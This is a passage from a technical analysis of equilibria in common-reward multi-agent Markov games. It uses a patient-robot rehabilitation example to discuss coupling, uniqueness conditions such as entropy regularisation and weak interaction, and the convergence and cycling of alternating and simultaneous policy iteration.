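and u₀(i, t) and u₁(j, t) are the expected private rewards at step t. Timing now matters, which is why the earlier game with early and late rewards had two equilibria under multiplication and only one under addition. In an ongoing game, timing loses influence as γ approaches 1, because (1 − γ)V(i, j) approaches g₀(i) × g₁(j). If the averages differ, both agents therefore have dominant policies once γ is high enough.

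### Coupling through the reward

Removing the shared state does not help if the reward itself depends on what the agents do together. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) notes that problems with independent transitions are not trivial for this reason. *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning* writes the value of such a problem as

r₀ᵀx + xᵀRy + r₁ᵀy.

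Here x lists how likely Agent 0 is to visit each of its states and take each action there, and y gives the same probabilities for Agent 1. The first and last terms are the agents' own rewards. Only the middle term couples the agents, through the matrix R, which contains the rewards that depend on both. With that term, the problem can have several local optima, and finding the best solution is NP-complete.

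In the motivating example, two Mars rovers travel independently. Each earns rewards for its own experiments, and there are extra rewards that depend on experiments both have completed. Suppose each rover has time to visit only one of two sites, and the joint result is worth 2 if both choose the second site, 1 if both choose the first and nothing if they separate. This is a single round of the matching game, although neither rover can affect the other's movements.

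A long-run product of private rewards is the special case where R = r₀r₁ᵀ and there are no separate terms. The value is then (r₀ᵀx)(r₁ᵀy), so each agent can maximise its own factor.

A shared state can create the same coupling through transitions alone. Suppose the next shared state is "high" if both agents choose 1, "middle" if both choose 0, and "low" if they differ. If arriving in these states gives rewards of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, the value table is the same as in the matching game, although the reward depends only on the next shared state.

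### How much coupling dominance can withstand

Suppose that the value is a sum of private terms plus some coupling,

V(i, j) = a(i) + b(j) + c(i, j), with c(i, j) always between −k and k.

If Agent 0's best private policy leads every other by more than 2k, it is dominant, because against any column the coupling can lower the best policy's value by at most k and raise a rival's by at most k. Only one agent needs such a lead for the equilibrium to be unique, so a patient with one clearly superior policy is enough, even if the robot's private terms are all nearly equal.

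The 2k threshold cannot be lowered without knowing more about the coupling. If the lead is smaller than 2k, a coupling of −k for the best policy and +k for a rival reverses their order in that column. But a second equilibrium can appear only if the coupling overcomes both agents' leads.

Any common-reward table can be split in this way. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, separate the part of a game in which payoffs are a sum of one term per player from a "normalised" common-interest part, whose entries add up to zero in every row and every column. They prove that two-player games whose payoffs are such a sum generically, meaning barring ties, have a strictly dominant strategy. For a common reward, the test for whether a table has no coupling at all is that

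V(i, j) − V(i′, j) − V(i, j′) + V(i′, j′) = 0

for every choice of two rows and two columns.

In the matching game this expression is 10 − 0 − 0 + 20 = 30, so there is coupling. The table's average is 7.5. Averaged over the other agent's two actions, action 1 leads action 0 by 5 for each agent. The coupling term is +7.5 when the actions match and −7.5 when they differ. Since 2k is 15, a lead of 5 is far too small to guarantee dominance. With the private terms fixed, changing k gives the following values.

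| k | Both play 0 | Actions differ | Both play 1 | Deterministic equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 14.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 15.5 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 2 |

The second equilibrium appears as k passes 2.5, where the lead of 5 equals 2k. Below that point, an agent prefers to play 1 even when its partner plays 0.

When rewards multiply, the corresponding condition uses ratios. Let V(i, j) = a(i) × b(j) × (1 + e(i, j)), with a and b positive and e between −δ and δ for some δ below 1. Agent 0's best private policy is dominant if its a(i) exceeds every other by a factor of more than (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). For example, if coupling can change values by up to 10%, the best policy's a(i) must be about 22% higher than the next highest to meet this condition.

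### Measuring coupling from the transitions

Computing k requires the whole table, so a measure based on the game's transitions would be more practical. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) define one, the dependence level E, in *Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*. E compares the game with the closest game in which each agent's state moves independently of the other's state and action. It is the largest difference between the two games in the probability of any set of next states, over all current states and joint actions.

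Suppose that rewards add, each depends only on one agent's part of the state and action, and each agent's policy uses only its own part. The independent game then has no coupling. Replacing its transitions with the real ones changes any value by at most

k = γER/(1 − γ)²,

where R is the range of the common reward per step. This follows from the Bellman equation, since a change of E in the transition probabilities shifts the expected next value by at most E times the range of values, R/(1 − γ), and the effect can accumulate over all later steps. With γ = 0.9 and R = 2, k is 180E. A private lead of 1, out of a possible range of 20, therefore guarantees dominance only if E is below about 0.0028.

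Jin and colleagues bound the loss of agents that learn separately from their own observations. If E is zero, two standard learning methods approach the best joint policy. Otherwise, the bound for independent Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the values of its own actions by trial and error, includes a term that does not vanish with more data. This term is 8nγE/(1 − γ)³, where n is the number of agents, or 14,400E for two agents at γ = 0.9. Since no value exceeds 20 in their setting, the bound is informative only if E is below about 0.0014.

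The measure can still be useful for comparing designs. In an experiment with three agents, Jin and colleagues let two of them share information and act as one. The three possible groupings had dependence levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Over 100 runs, both learning methods performed best with the grouping at 0.5, although the theoretical bound is of no use at that level.

In the co-adaptive game, both agents also see a shared state that belongs to neither. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) has a similar setup, in which each agent's policy depends on the environment and the agent's own state. It bounds how much other agents can affect one agent's transitions by a number δ, and at δ = 0 the environment evolves independently of the agents. If rewards are also additive, with one term for each agent, dominant policies can still exist in such an environment because neither agent can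 change anything that affects the other's reward.

Guo and colleagues' model leaves out states that neither the patient nor the robot controls, and they give the weather as an example. If rewards are multiplied, even the weather could couple the agents. If each had to rest part of the time, both could gain by resting in the same weather, and they might have more than one way to coordinate.

The value under one fixed pair of policies can be a sum of one term for each agent's state even when neither agent has a dominant policy. Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, show that the value separates this way for all private rewards exactly when the joint transition matrix is a linear combination of Kronecker products. This differs from the separation that dominance needs, because both terms may change when either agent changes its policy. For example, suppose both agents' next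 private states are good if their actions match and bad if they differ. The value separates across the two states for any pair of constant actions, but each agent's best action depends on the other's, so neither has a dominant policy.

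## Other conditions that make the equilibrium unique

If one agent has a dominant policy, its best response does not depend on the other agent's policy. An equilibrium can also be unique when best responses do depend on the other agent's policy, if they change little enough when that policy changes, the value has a suitable shape, or both agents randomise enough. These conditions exclude many games, and requiring enough randomisation usually means replacing the original game with a different one.

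### Weak interaction

Suppose the patient and the robot choose efforts x and y between 0 and 1, and the two efforts should add up to 1. Both receive the reward

r = −(x + y − 1)² − c(x² + y²),

where c sets the cost of effort. The patient's best response is x = (1 − y)/(1 + c), and the robot's has the same form. At c = 0.5, a change in one agent's effort moves the other's best response by two thirds as much. The map from a pair of efforts to the pair of best responses is therefore a contraction, with a single fixed point at x = y = 0.4. At c = 0 the best response moves by as much as the partner's effort did, so the map no longer contracts, and every pair with x + y = 1 is an equilibrium.

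Horst (2004), in *Stationary Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games with Weakly Interacting Players*, applies this idea to Markov games with continuous actions. For two agents, the condition is

L + (γ/(1 − γ)) · M · K ≤ κα, for some κ below 1.

- α is the rate at which an agent's marginal reward falls as its own action increases.
- L limits how much the other agent's action can shift that marginal reward.
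- M is the largest reward in absolute terms.
- K limits how much the agents' actions can shift the marginal effect of an action on the transition probabilities. It is 0 if those probabilities are linear in the actions.

In the effort example, α is 2 + 2c and L is 2, so the ratio L/α is two thirds at c = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the factor in front of M is 9, so even a small K can break the condition.

Horst's proof begins with a guess about future values. Given the guess, the agents face a one-shot game in each state, and the condition makes their best responses contract, so each game has exactly one equilibrium. Horst then uses Schauder's fixed-point theorem to show that some guess equals the values these equilibria produce. This proves existence but not uniqueness, because more than one guess might do this. Horst sees no reason to expect a unique equilibrium in the full game, and notes that the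 economy in one of the paper's examples may get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium.

If the agents share a reward and both see the whole state, however, uniqueness does follow.

1. Take any equilibrium that holds from every state, and let F be its value. In each state, its actions form an equilibrium of the one-shot game that pays the reward now plus γ times the expected F of the next state.
2. The pair of actions with the highest payoff in that one-shot game is also an equilibrium, because the agents share the payoff. Weak interaction allows only one equilibrium, so the two pairs are the same.
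3. F therefore solves the joint Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution.

The only equilibrium is then also the best one. With private states, step 2 can fail for the same reason as in the existence proof.

Weak interaction also rules out finite action sets. Treating the probability of each action as a continuous choice does not help, because the expected reward is linear in an agent's own probabilities, so α is 0. Horst explicitly excludes such games. The condition therefore does not cover the co-adaptive model, where each agent picks from a short list of controllers.

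Neuman and Tuschmann (2026), in *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*, prove uniqueness for a dynamic game in which many players interact with their neighbours in a network. Their best-response map is a contraction, and their proof also assumes strongly concave utilities. If the players' individual noise terms are independent, the correlation between two players' actions falls exponentially with their distance in the network.

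### Diagonal strict concavity

A contraction is not the only way to exclude a second equilibrium. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, uses the slopes of the payoffs instead. For a pair of policies x, let g(x) list the gradient of each agent's payoff with respect to its own policy. The game is diagonally strictly concave if

(g(x) − g(y)) · (x − y) < 0

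for any two different pairs x and y. A more general version gives each agent's gradient a positive weight.

To prove uniqueness, suppose x and y are both equilibria. No agent can gain by moving from its policy in x towards its policy in y, so g(x) · (y − x) ≤ 0. Likewise, g(y) · (x − y) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (g(x) − g(y)) · (x − y) ≥ 0, which contradicts the condition unless x = y.

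With a common reward and equal weights, the condition means the value is strictly concave in both agents' policies together, so its single maximum is the only equilibrium. The effort example meets the condition whenever c is above 0.

Discounted values in Markov games with finitely many actions rarely have this shape. If p and q are the agents' probabilities of playing action 1 in the matching game, the value is

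V = 10 × (3pq − p − q + 1).

For a fixed q, the value is linear in p, so two pairs that differ only in p violate the strict inequality. The inequality fails for the same reason in every one-shot game with randomised policies, including games with a dominant policy. The value of the matching game is also convex rather than concave when p and q increase together. It is 10 at p = q = 0 and 20 at p = q = 1, but only 7.5 halfway between them.

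With several states, an agent's value may not be concave in its policy, even if it is the only agent. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 only if it chooses correctly in two successive states, and any mistake ends the game. If it chooses correctly with probabilities p₁ and p₂, its value is γp₁p₂. This is 0 when both probabilities are 0 and γ when both are 1, but only γ/4 halfway between, where a concave function would be at least γ/2. The best policy is still unique, with p₁ = p₂ = 1.

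### Entropy and the logit response

One can create the missing curvature by rewarding the agents for randomising. The entropy of a policy, −Σ p(a) ln p(a), is 0 if the agent always chooses the same action and largest if it chooses all actions equally often. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) describes a game in which each agent maximises its reward plus t times the entropy of its own policy. An equilibrium of this game is called a logit or quantal response equilibrium, and t is called the temperature.

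With two actions whose expected rewards are u₀ and u₁, the best response in the altered game is to play action 1 with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₀)/t)).

This response is close to an ordinary best response when the temperature t is low, and close to 1/2 when t is high. In the matching game, u₁ − u₀ = 3q − 1, where q is the partner's probability of playing action 1. The slope of the response in q is at most 3/(4t), so the response map is a contraction if t is above 0.75.

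| Temperature t | Probability of action 1 in equilibrium | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.06, 0.19 or 0.999 | 0.89, 0.73 or 1.99 |
| 0.35 | 0.997 | 1.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

At t = 1, the unique equilibrium yields 1.33 per step, compared with 2 at the best equilibrium of the original game. The unique equilibrium is not an equilibrium of the original game, because in that game an agent whose partner plays action 1 with probability 0.80 would earn 1.61 per step by always playing action 1.

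The contraction condition requires more randomness than uniqueness does. The inferior equilibrium disappears once t passes about 0.32, where the agents still earn almost 2 at the remaining equilibrium. The guarantee begins only at 0.75, where the reward is about a sixth lower. Sun, Liu and colleagues find a similar trade-off in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (2024) for agents that learn separately by following gradients. With enough entropy, the agents converge to the logit equilibrium at a linear rate, but with that much entropy the logit equilibrium does not approximate a Nash equilibrium.

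A different proof shows why a common reward needs a minimum temperature. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) compares two logit equilibria of the same game using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let δ₀ and δ₁ be the differences between the two equilibria in each agent's probability of action 1. For the matching game, the comparison gives

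t × (sum of the divergences, in both directions and for both agents) = 6δ₀δ₁.

The left side is at least 4t(δ₀² + δ₁²), and the right side is at most 3(δ₀² + δ₁²), so both differences are 0 if t is above 0.75. The right side is positive when both agents shift in the same direction, because each agent's shift makes the other's more worthwhile. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain cancels the other's loss, so the right side is 0 and any positive temperature makes the equilibrium unique. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) establishes this for zero-sum games with many states.

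### Which equilibrium survives

In the matching game, the surviving equilibrium favours the better action, but this depends on how many actions there are. Suppose each agent has ten interchangeable versions of action 0, and any two of them match for a reward of 1. The game is the same in substance, but entropy now favours action 0 because an agent can spread its probability over the ten versions. At t = 1 the logit equilibrium is still unique, but each agent plays action 1 with probability only 0.04 and earns 0.93 per step. A designer who gives a robot many similar controllers could cause this by accident.

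In a Markov game, the temperature also has to be high relative to future values. Suppose the agents play the matching game once and then receive the resulting reward at every step forever. At γ = 0.9 the stakes are ten times as high, so the contraction condition requires t above 7.5 instead of 0.75. If each agent's payoff includes both agents' entropy bonuses, the altered game has a common payoff. The three-step proof for weak interaction then applies whenever each one-shot game has only one logit equilibrium.

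### Risk aversion

Risk aversion can make the equilibrium of a one-shot game unique whatever the rewards are. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, have each agent prepare for an imaginary adversary that changes the partner's action probabilities to hurt the agent. A penalty keeps the adversary close to the partner's real policy, and another term encourages the agent to randomise. The uniqueness proof applies Rosen's argument to a game with four players, the two agents and their adversaries. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, weaken the requirement by allowing weights, as Rosen did. For two standard choices of penalty and randomisation term, the equilibrium is unique if

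16 · ε₀ · ε₁ · τ₀ · τ₁ > 1,

where ε₀ and ε₁ are the weights on randomisation and τ₀ and τ₁ are the agents' degrees of risk aversion.

This condition does not involve the rewards, but it may leave the agents with much lower rewards. If we multiply the rewards of the matching game by a large number and keep the weights fixed, the penalties become negligible. Each agent then chooses the policy that does best against the worst its partner could do. It plays action 1 with probability close to 1/3, which guarantees about 2/3 of a unit per step on the original scale. The unique equilibrium approaches the randomised equilibrium of the matching game, which is the worst of that game's three equilibria.

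Extending the result to Markov games also requires a low enough discount factor. The 2025 paper gives the explicit bound

γ ≤ α/(α + 2L(√n₀ + √n₁)),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of actions, α measures the strength of the concavity and L limits how fast the penalty changes. With two actions each and α = L, γ could be at most 0.15.

Another problem with this theorem is that it requires the penalty D to be both a metric and strongly convex, which is impossible. If m is the midpoint between two policies p and q, strong convexity and symmetry make D(m, p) and D(m, q) each less than half of D(p, q). Their sum is then less than D(p, q), which violates the triangle inequality. The 2026 paper adds a version for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not a metric, so this objection does not apply to it. That version still requires γ to be below some threshold.

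### When the randomness is part of the game

In some games, the randomness comes from the world rather than from an added bonus, so the logit equilibrium is an equilibrium of the real game. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (Blevins and Jeong, 2026) studies firms that decide at random times whether to switch between two options, such as entering or leaving a market. Before each decision, a firm privately observes a random shock to its payoffs, so its choice looks random to its rivals.

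They prove that the whole dynamic game has a unique equilibrium if firms discount the future heavily enough. For two firms with logit choice probabilities that each decide at rate λ, the condition is

ρ² > λ(U + λΨ)/2,

where ρ is the discount rate, U is the range of profits per unit of time and Ψ is the range of switching costs across states. Suppose each firm decides once per unit of time on average and Ψ is 0. A discount factor of 0.9 per unit of time corresponds to ρ = 0.105, so U must be below about 0.022, measured on the scale of the random shocks. The shocks must therefore be far larger than the differences in profit.

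Blevins and Jeong's general condition is much stricter than necessary. They searched for equilibria in 100 million versions of a game with two firms and found a single equilibrium in 96.7% of them, but the condition identified only 1.0% of those cases.

A more specialised condition places no limit on how patient the firms are. If a firm recovers its full entry cost when it leaves, and both firms decide at the same rate λ, the equilibrium is unique whenever a rival's presence reduces profit by less than 3.68λ. Frequent decisions help because neither firm can commit to staying in the market for long.

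### Values with no inferior stationary point

A game can have many equilibria without having an inferior one. In the effort example with c = 0, every pair with x + y = 1 is an equilibrium, and all of them earn the maximum of 0. A condition that covers such ties is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality,

‖∇V‖² ≥ 2μ(V⋆ − V), for some μ > 0,

where ∇V is the gradient of the common value with respect to both agents' policies and V⋆ is the highest value. Wherever the gradient is 0, the value must equal V⋆. In the effort example, the squared gradient is 8(x + y − 1)² and the shortfall from the maximum is (x + y − 1)², so the inequality holds with μ = 4.

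At an equilibrium in the interior of the policy set, neither agent can gain by a small change, so both parts of the gradient are 0, and the inequality then implies that the value is the highest possible. The matching game violates the inequality at p = q = 1/3, where the gradient is 0 but the value is only 6.7.

Excluding equilibria at corners requires a stronger version of the inequality, one that counts only the directions in which the agents can move. For example, at p = q = 0, the inferior deterministic equilibrium, each agent's gradient is −10, but neither can lower a probability that is already 0.

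The inequality must also hold for both agents jointly. In the matching game, each agent's own problem is linear once the partner's policy is fixed, so it has no inferior stopping point. But the two agents together can still stop at an inferior point, because both must change their policies to leave it.

Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, use this kind of condition in a setting close to rehabilitation. Two agents work towards an objective that only one of them knows. The other, the helper, sees actions but never the objective's values or gradients. If the objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality and its gradient does not change too abruptly, their learning algorithm converges to optimal policies. They tested it with people working with a machine and with a reinforcement learning agent balancing a pole on a cart. The guarantee holds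 even though the helper lacks this information, but the inequality already assumes that every stationary point of the objective is optimal.

### How many equilibria a typical game has

Even without these conditions, discounted Markov games with finitely many states and actions generically have finitely many equilibria in policies that depend only on the state (Haller and Lagunoff 2000, cited by Blevins and Jeong). "Generically" means for all rewards except a negligible set, such as those with exact ties. Herings and Peeters (2004) proved that the number of equilibria is also generically odd.

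The earlier table with a tie is such an exception. If Agent 1 plays B, both of Agent 0's policies earn 1. B is a best response for Agent 1 as long as Agent 0 plays A with probability 1/2 or less. Every such probability gives another equilibrium worth 1, so there are infinitely many. Lowering the reward for both playing B from 1 to 0.99 leaves only the equilibrium worth 2. Raising it to 1.01 instead gives three equilibria, two deterministic and one randomised.

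These theorems let each agent's rewards vary separately. Games with a common reward are a negligible set among all games, so the theorems do not automatically apply to them. The matching game does have an odd number of equilibria (three).

The theorem is useful in a numerical search, because finding an even number of equilibria suggests that the search has missed one. Blevins and Jeong searched further when they found an even number, although the theorem covers discrete time and their game runs in continuous time. Besides the games with one equilibrium, they found about 3.3 million with three, 1,884 with five and 12 with seven. Multiple equilibria were more common where a market could support one firm but not two. When firms in such markets were patient and made decisions reasonably often, 16% of the games had more than one equilibrium.

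The number of equilibria can be finite and still very large. Blevins and Jeong cite work by Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2016) on models of price competition that can have hundreds of millions of equilibria.

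## Alternating and simultaneous policy iteration

Two agents can revise their policies in turn or at the same time. If they share a reward and both see the whole state, taking turns always ends at a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. If they revise at the same time, they may never stop, even in the matching game. Private states complicate both procedures, because an agent may not be able to tell which action is an improvement.

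### The alternating algorithm

*Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) gives a version of policy iteration in which the agents improve their policies one at a time. For two agents with a common reward, it runs as follows.

1. Begin with any pair of deterministic policies π₀ and π₁.
2. Evaluation: solve the Bellman equations for the pair's value V(s) in every state.
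3. Agent 0's turn: in each state, switch to the action a₀ with the highest score, r(s, a₀, π₁(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a₀, π₁(s)) · V(s′). Keep the current action if it ties for the highest.
4. Agent 1's turn: do the same for a₁, using Agent 0's new action and the same V.
5. If neither policy changed, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose the agents in the matching game start with Agent 0 playing 0 and Agent 1 playing 1, a pair with value 0. Agent 0 scores its current action at 0 and action 1 at 2, so it switches. Agent 1 then scores action 0 at 0 and action 1 at 2, so it stays with action 1. The new pair has value 20, and neither agent switches in the next round.

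If each agent has ten actions, the algorithm compares 20 scores per state, while a planner who controls both agents would compare 100. In general, with m agents and s actions each, the algorithm compares s × m scores per state instead of s^m.

Su and colleagues use longer turns, in which an agent runs policy iteration until it finds a best response, then signals the other agent to begin. The same proof covers both versions.

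### Why it stops at an equilibrium

The proof follows one round of the algorithm.

1. By the Bellman equation, the old pair of actions in state s has a score of exactly V(s). Agent 0's choice cannot lower the score, and neither can Agent 1's. The new pair's score is therefore V(s) + g(s), where g(s) is at least 0 in every state.
2. Let P be the transition matrix under the new pair. The new pair's value exceeds the old one by g + γPg + γ²P²g + …, and no term in this series is negative. The value therefore does not fall in any state, and in state s it rises by at least g(s).
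3. A pair of policies cannot return after the value has risen. There are finitely many pairs, so at some point a round leaves the value unchanged.
4. In that round g is 0 everywhere, so Agent 0's old action already had the highest score in every state, and Agent 0 keeps it. Agent 1 then faces the same policy as before and also keeps its own.
5. Each agent's policy now satisfies that agent's Bellman optimality equation with the other's policy fixed. Each is a best response, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

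Step 1 depends on the common reward. If the rewards differed, Agent 1's choice could lower Agent 0's value.

The proof allows the agents' order to change from round to round, as Bertsekas notes. An agent also does not have to pick the best action, as long as it switches to a better one whenever there is one. A patient could therefore move to a slightly better exercise instead of the best one, and the process would still end at an equilibrium.

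Guo and colleagues use a threshold rule under which the patient switches only for a gain of at least η. This weakens the result because the patient may stop short of a best response, but they prove that the loss is at most η/(1 − γ), which is 50η at γ = 0.98.

### Ties

Su and colleagues prove that the value never falls, but they don't say what an agent does when two actions tie. The value table below shows why this matters.

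| | Agent 1's policy A | Agent 1's policy B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 0's policy A** | 1 | 2 |
| **Agent 0's policy B** | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both agents start with A. Agent 0's two policies tie, and it moves to B. Agent 1's policies then tie, and it also moves to B. The value is still 1 after a full round, so an algorithm that stops when the value stops rising would end here. But both agents playing B is not an equilibrium, because Agent 0 could get 2 by going back to A. Under Bertsekas's rule, Agent 0 would have kept A, and Agent 1 would have moved to B for a value of 2.

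If every entry in the table were equal and the agents broke ties at random, an algorithm that stops only when the policies stop changing could run forever. Bertsekas points out that in such cases the policies may cycle, but their values still converge to the value of an equilibrium.

A fixed order of preference among the actions also prevents cycling. While the value stays the same, an agent can then switch only to an action it ranks higher, so it eventually runs out of actions to switch to. The omission is a gap in the proof of Su and colleagues, but it probably makes little difference to their simulations, because many programs choose the first of several tied actions.

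### Person-by-person optimality

Team theory studies groups whose members share a goal but may have different information. In this field, a pair of policies is "person-by-person optimal" if neither agent can improve it alone. Bertsekas traces the idea to work by Jacob Marschak, Roy Radner and Hans Witsenhausen between the 1950s and the 1970s. Under a common reward, a person-by-person optimal pair is the same as a Nash equilibrium, so it may not be the best pair.

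Alternating improvement resembles coordinate ascent, which maximises a function by changing one variable at a time. On a smooth, strictly concave function, this method finds the maximum. In the earlier effort example with c = 0.5, if the robot starts with no effort, the patient responds with 0.67, the robot with 0.22, and the patient with 0.52. Their efforts eventually converge to 0.4 each. On other functions, coordinate ascent can stop at a point where only changing several variables at once would help.

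The agents can also get stuck when a constraint links their actions. Bertsekas (2020), in *Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the agents' actions must add up to 1. If the patient's and the robot's efforts had to add up to exactly 1, neither could change its effort alone, so every allowed pair would be person-by-person optimal, however bad it was. A designer can avoid this by penalizing violations of the constraint instead of forbidding them, as in the effort example.

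The 2020 paper also proves convergence for an alternating form of value iteration, in which each agent in turn updates the values and its own policy together. The proof assumes that no two pairs of policies have the same value in every state. The matching game violates this assumption because both mismatched pairs are worth 0, but the algorithm still converges there. Bertsekas has no example where the algorithm fails without the assumption, but doubts that convergence could easily be proved without it.

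### The information condition

In the co-adaptive game, an agent's policy cannot depend on the other agent's private state, but the score of an action can. Su and colleagues therefore add an information condition to their convergence theorem. For any given s₀ and sₛ, Agent 0's highest-scoring action must be the same for every value of s₁. The corresponding requirement applies to Agent 1.

The proof needs this condition because g has to be at least 0 in every state. If Agent 0 cannot distinguish two states, it must use the same action in both, and an action that raises the score in one may lower it in the other.

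Suppose Agent 1's private state is 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step, and Agent 1's policy is to play that value. The rewards are those of the matching game, with γ = 0.9. Agent 0's observation never changes, and its current policy is to always play 1.

| Agent 1's private state | Value of "always 1" | Score of action 0 | g if Agent 0 switches | Value of "always 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
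| 0 | 9 | 10 | +1 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 11 | 9 | −2 | 4.5 |

The greedy action is 0 in the first row and 1 in the second. If a program runs the update in the first row and applies the result to both, Agent 0 switches to "always 0", which appears to gain 1 but lowers its average value from 10 to 5. A later update in the second row would make it switch back, so Agent 0 could alternate between the two policies even though Agent 1 never changes.

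One way to avoid this is to compare whole policies. For a fixed starting distribution, Agent 0 can compute the value of each policy it is allowed to use and choose one with the highest value. The value then never falls from one turn to the next. If the agents also keep their current policies when there is a tie, they reach an equilibrium for that distribution without the information condition. Su and colleagues' definition of alternating updates describes this kind of choice, but their theorem uses the usual state-by-state improvement.

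Comparing whole policies takes more computation, because the number of policies grows quickly with the size of the state. Averaging an action's scores over the hidden states, weighted by how often they occur, requires less computation. But this does not guarantee an improvement, because changing the policy can also change how often the hidden states occur.

The information condition is hard to check in advance because it depends on the updates as well as the game. The greedy action depends on the current values, which depend on both policies, so the condition may hold in one round and fail in the next. In a game with 256 pairs of policies, a designer could test every pair, but would need the full model. The agents cannot run this test because it involves states they cannot see. The condition always holds if neither agent has a private state, or if there is no shared state and the agents'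 private rewards are additive.

The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Su and colleagues found that it held in 516 of 1,000 randomly generated games. In 652 games, the agents reached the best equilibrium from every starting pair they tried, so at least 136 of those games did not meet the condition. Meeting the condition also does not guarantee that the agents reach the best equilibrium. In the game that Su and colleagues print in full, the condition holds, but the agents can stop at an inferior equilibrium.

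### How simultaneous improvement cycles

When both agents improve at once, each responds to a policy that the other is about to abandon. If Agent 0 plays 0 and Agent 1 plays 1 in the matching game, each switches to match the other, so Agent 0 now plays 1 and Agent 1 plays 0. They are still mismatched and switch back in the next round, so the iteration cycles forever between two joint policies with value 0.

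Simultaneous improvement can also lower the value. In an example from Bertsekas, restated in terms of rewards, the agents receive 2 if their actions differ, 1 if both play 0, and nothing if both play 1. If both start with 0, each expects to get 2 by switching. Both switch and get nothing, then both switch back. At γ = 0.9, the value alternates between 10 and 0, although a value of 20 is achievable.

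The convergence proof fails at step 1. Each agent's new action on its own improves on the old pair of actions, but the two new actions together may not.

In a common-reward table without ties, these two-step cycles are the only way simultaneous best responses can fail to converge. Agent 0's policy in round 2 is a best response to Agent 1's policy in round 1, which is a best response to Agent 0's policy in round 0. The same is true with the agents swapped. A simultaneous run therefore consists of two separate alternating runs, each of which ends at an equilibrium. If both reach the same equilibrium, the agents stay there. Otherwise, they alternate forever between two policy pairs, each combining one agent's policy from one equilibrium with the other agent's policy from the other equilibrium.

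In such a table, simultaneous best responses therefore converge from every start if and only if there is exactly one deterministic equilibrium. If there are two, the agents cycle when each starts with its policy from a different equilibrium. If one agent has a dominant policy, there is only one equilibrium, so the agents cannot cycle.

Agents that reach a pair strictly better than every other will also stay there, because neither has a reason to switch. With ties, they can leave an optimal pair for a worse one. For example, if the reward is 0 when both agents play action 1, and is 1 otherwise, then both playing action 0 is optimal. But each agent is indifferent between its two actions, and if both switch, the reward falls to 0.

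### The oscillation in the rehabilitation example

Guo and colleagues report a cycle in their numerical example. The patient starts with policy 1111 and the robot with 1100, a pair with value 0.174. The result depends on the patient's threshold η.

| Threshold η | Patient's and robot's final policies | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.000106 | 1111 and 1111 | 0.180 |
| 0.0001 | 0111 and 1100 | 0.187 |
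| 0.00008 | 0001 and 1100 | 0.207 |
| 0.00006 | 0000 and 1100 | 0.210 |
| Below 0.00003 | Alternates: 0000 and 1100, then 1010 and 1110 | 0.210, then 0.196 |

The last row is puzzling. The pair with value 0.210 is the best of all 256, so exact best responses would keep both agents there, even if they update simultaneously.

Partial observation could explain why the patient leaves, because the information condition fails at the best pair. When the patient's private state and the shared state are both 0, the patient's best action depends on the robot's private state. If the robot's private state is 0, action 1 is better, with an expected immediate reward of 0.0029 compared with 0.0021 for action 0. If it is 1, action 0 is better, with 0.0050 compared with 0.0025 for action 1. Including future rewards at γ = 0.98 hardly changes these differences.

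If the patient maximised immediate rewards as though the robot's private state were always 0, its policy would change from 0000 to 1010. The robot's best response to 1010 is 1110, which gives the second pair in the reported cycle. But this does not explain why the agents return to the first pair. The printed matrices imply that the second pair is also an equilibrium, though an inferior one.

Another possible cause of the cycle is that the agents update their policies using discounted values, while Guo and colleagues compare policies by their long-run averages. With a low discount factor, agents may leave the policy pair with the best average because another gives higher rewards at first. But discounting alone does not explain the cycle either, because both pairs in it are still equilibria at γ = 0.5, the lower of the example's two discount factors, if the hidden states are weighted by how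 often they occur.

The four combinations of these policies suggest another explanation. Their average rewards per step, divided by 1 − 0.98 to match the scale of the reported values, are as follows.

| | Robot plays 1100 | Robot plays 1110 |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient plays 0000** | 0.209 | 0.181 |
| **Patient plays 1010** | 0.188 | 0.195 |

This table has the same structure as the matching game. From either mismatched pair, simultaneous best responses would alternate between values of 0.181 and 0.188. The patient would choose 0000 in response to 1100, and 1010 in response to 1110. If a program recorded each new patient policy next to the robot policy it responded to, it would list exactly the two pairs that Guo and colleagues report. It is only a conjecture that their program did this, since they do not describe how they recorded the cycle.

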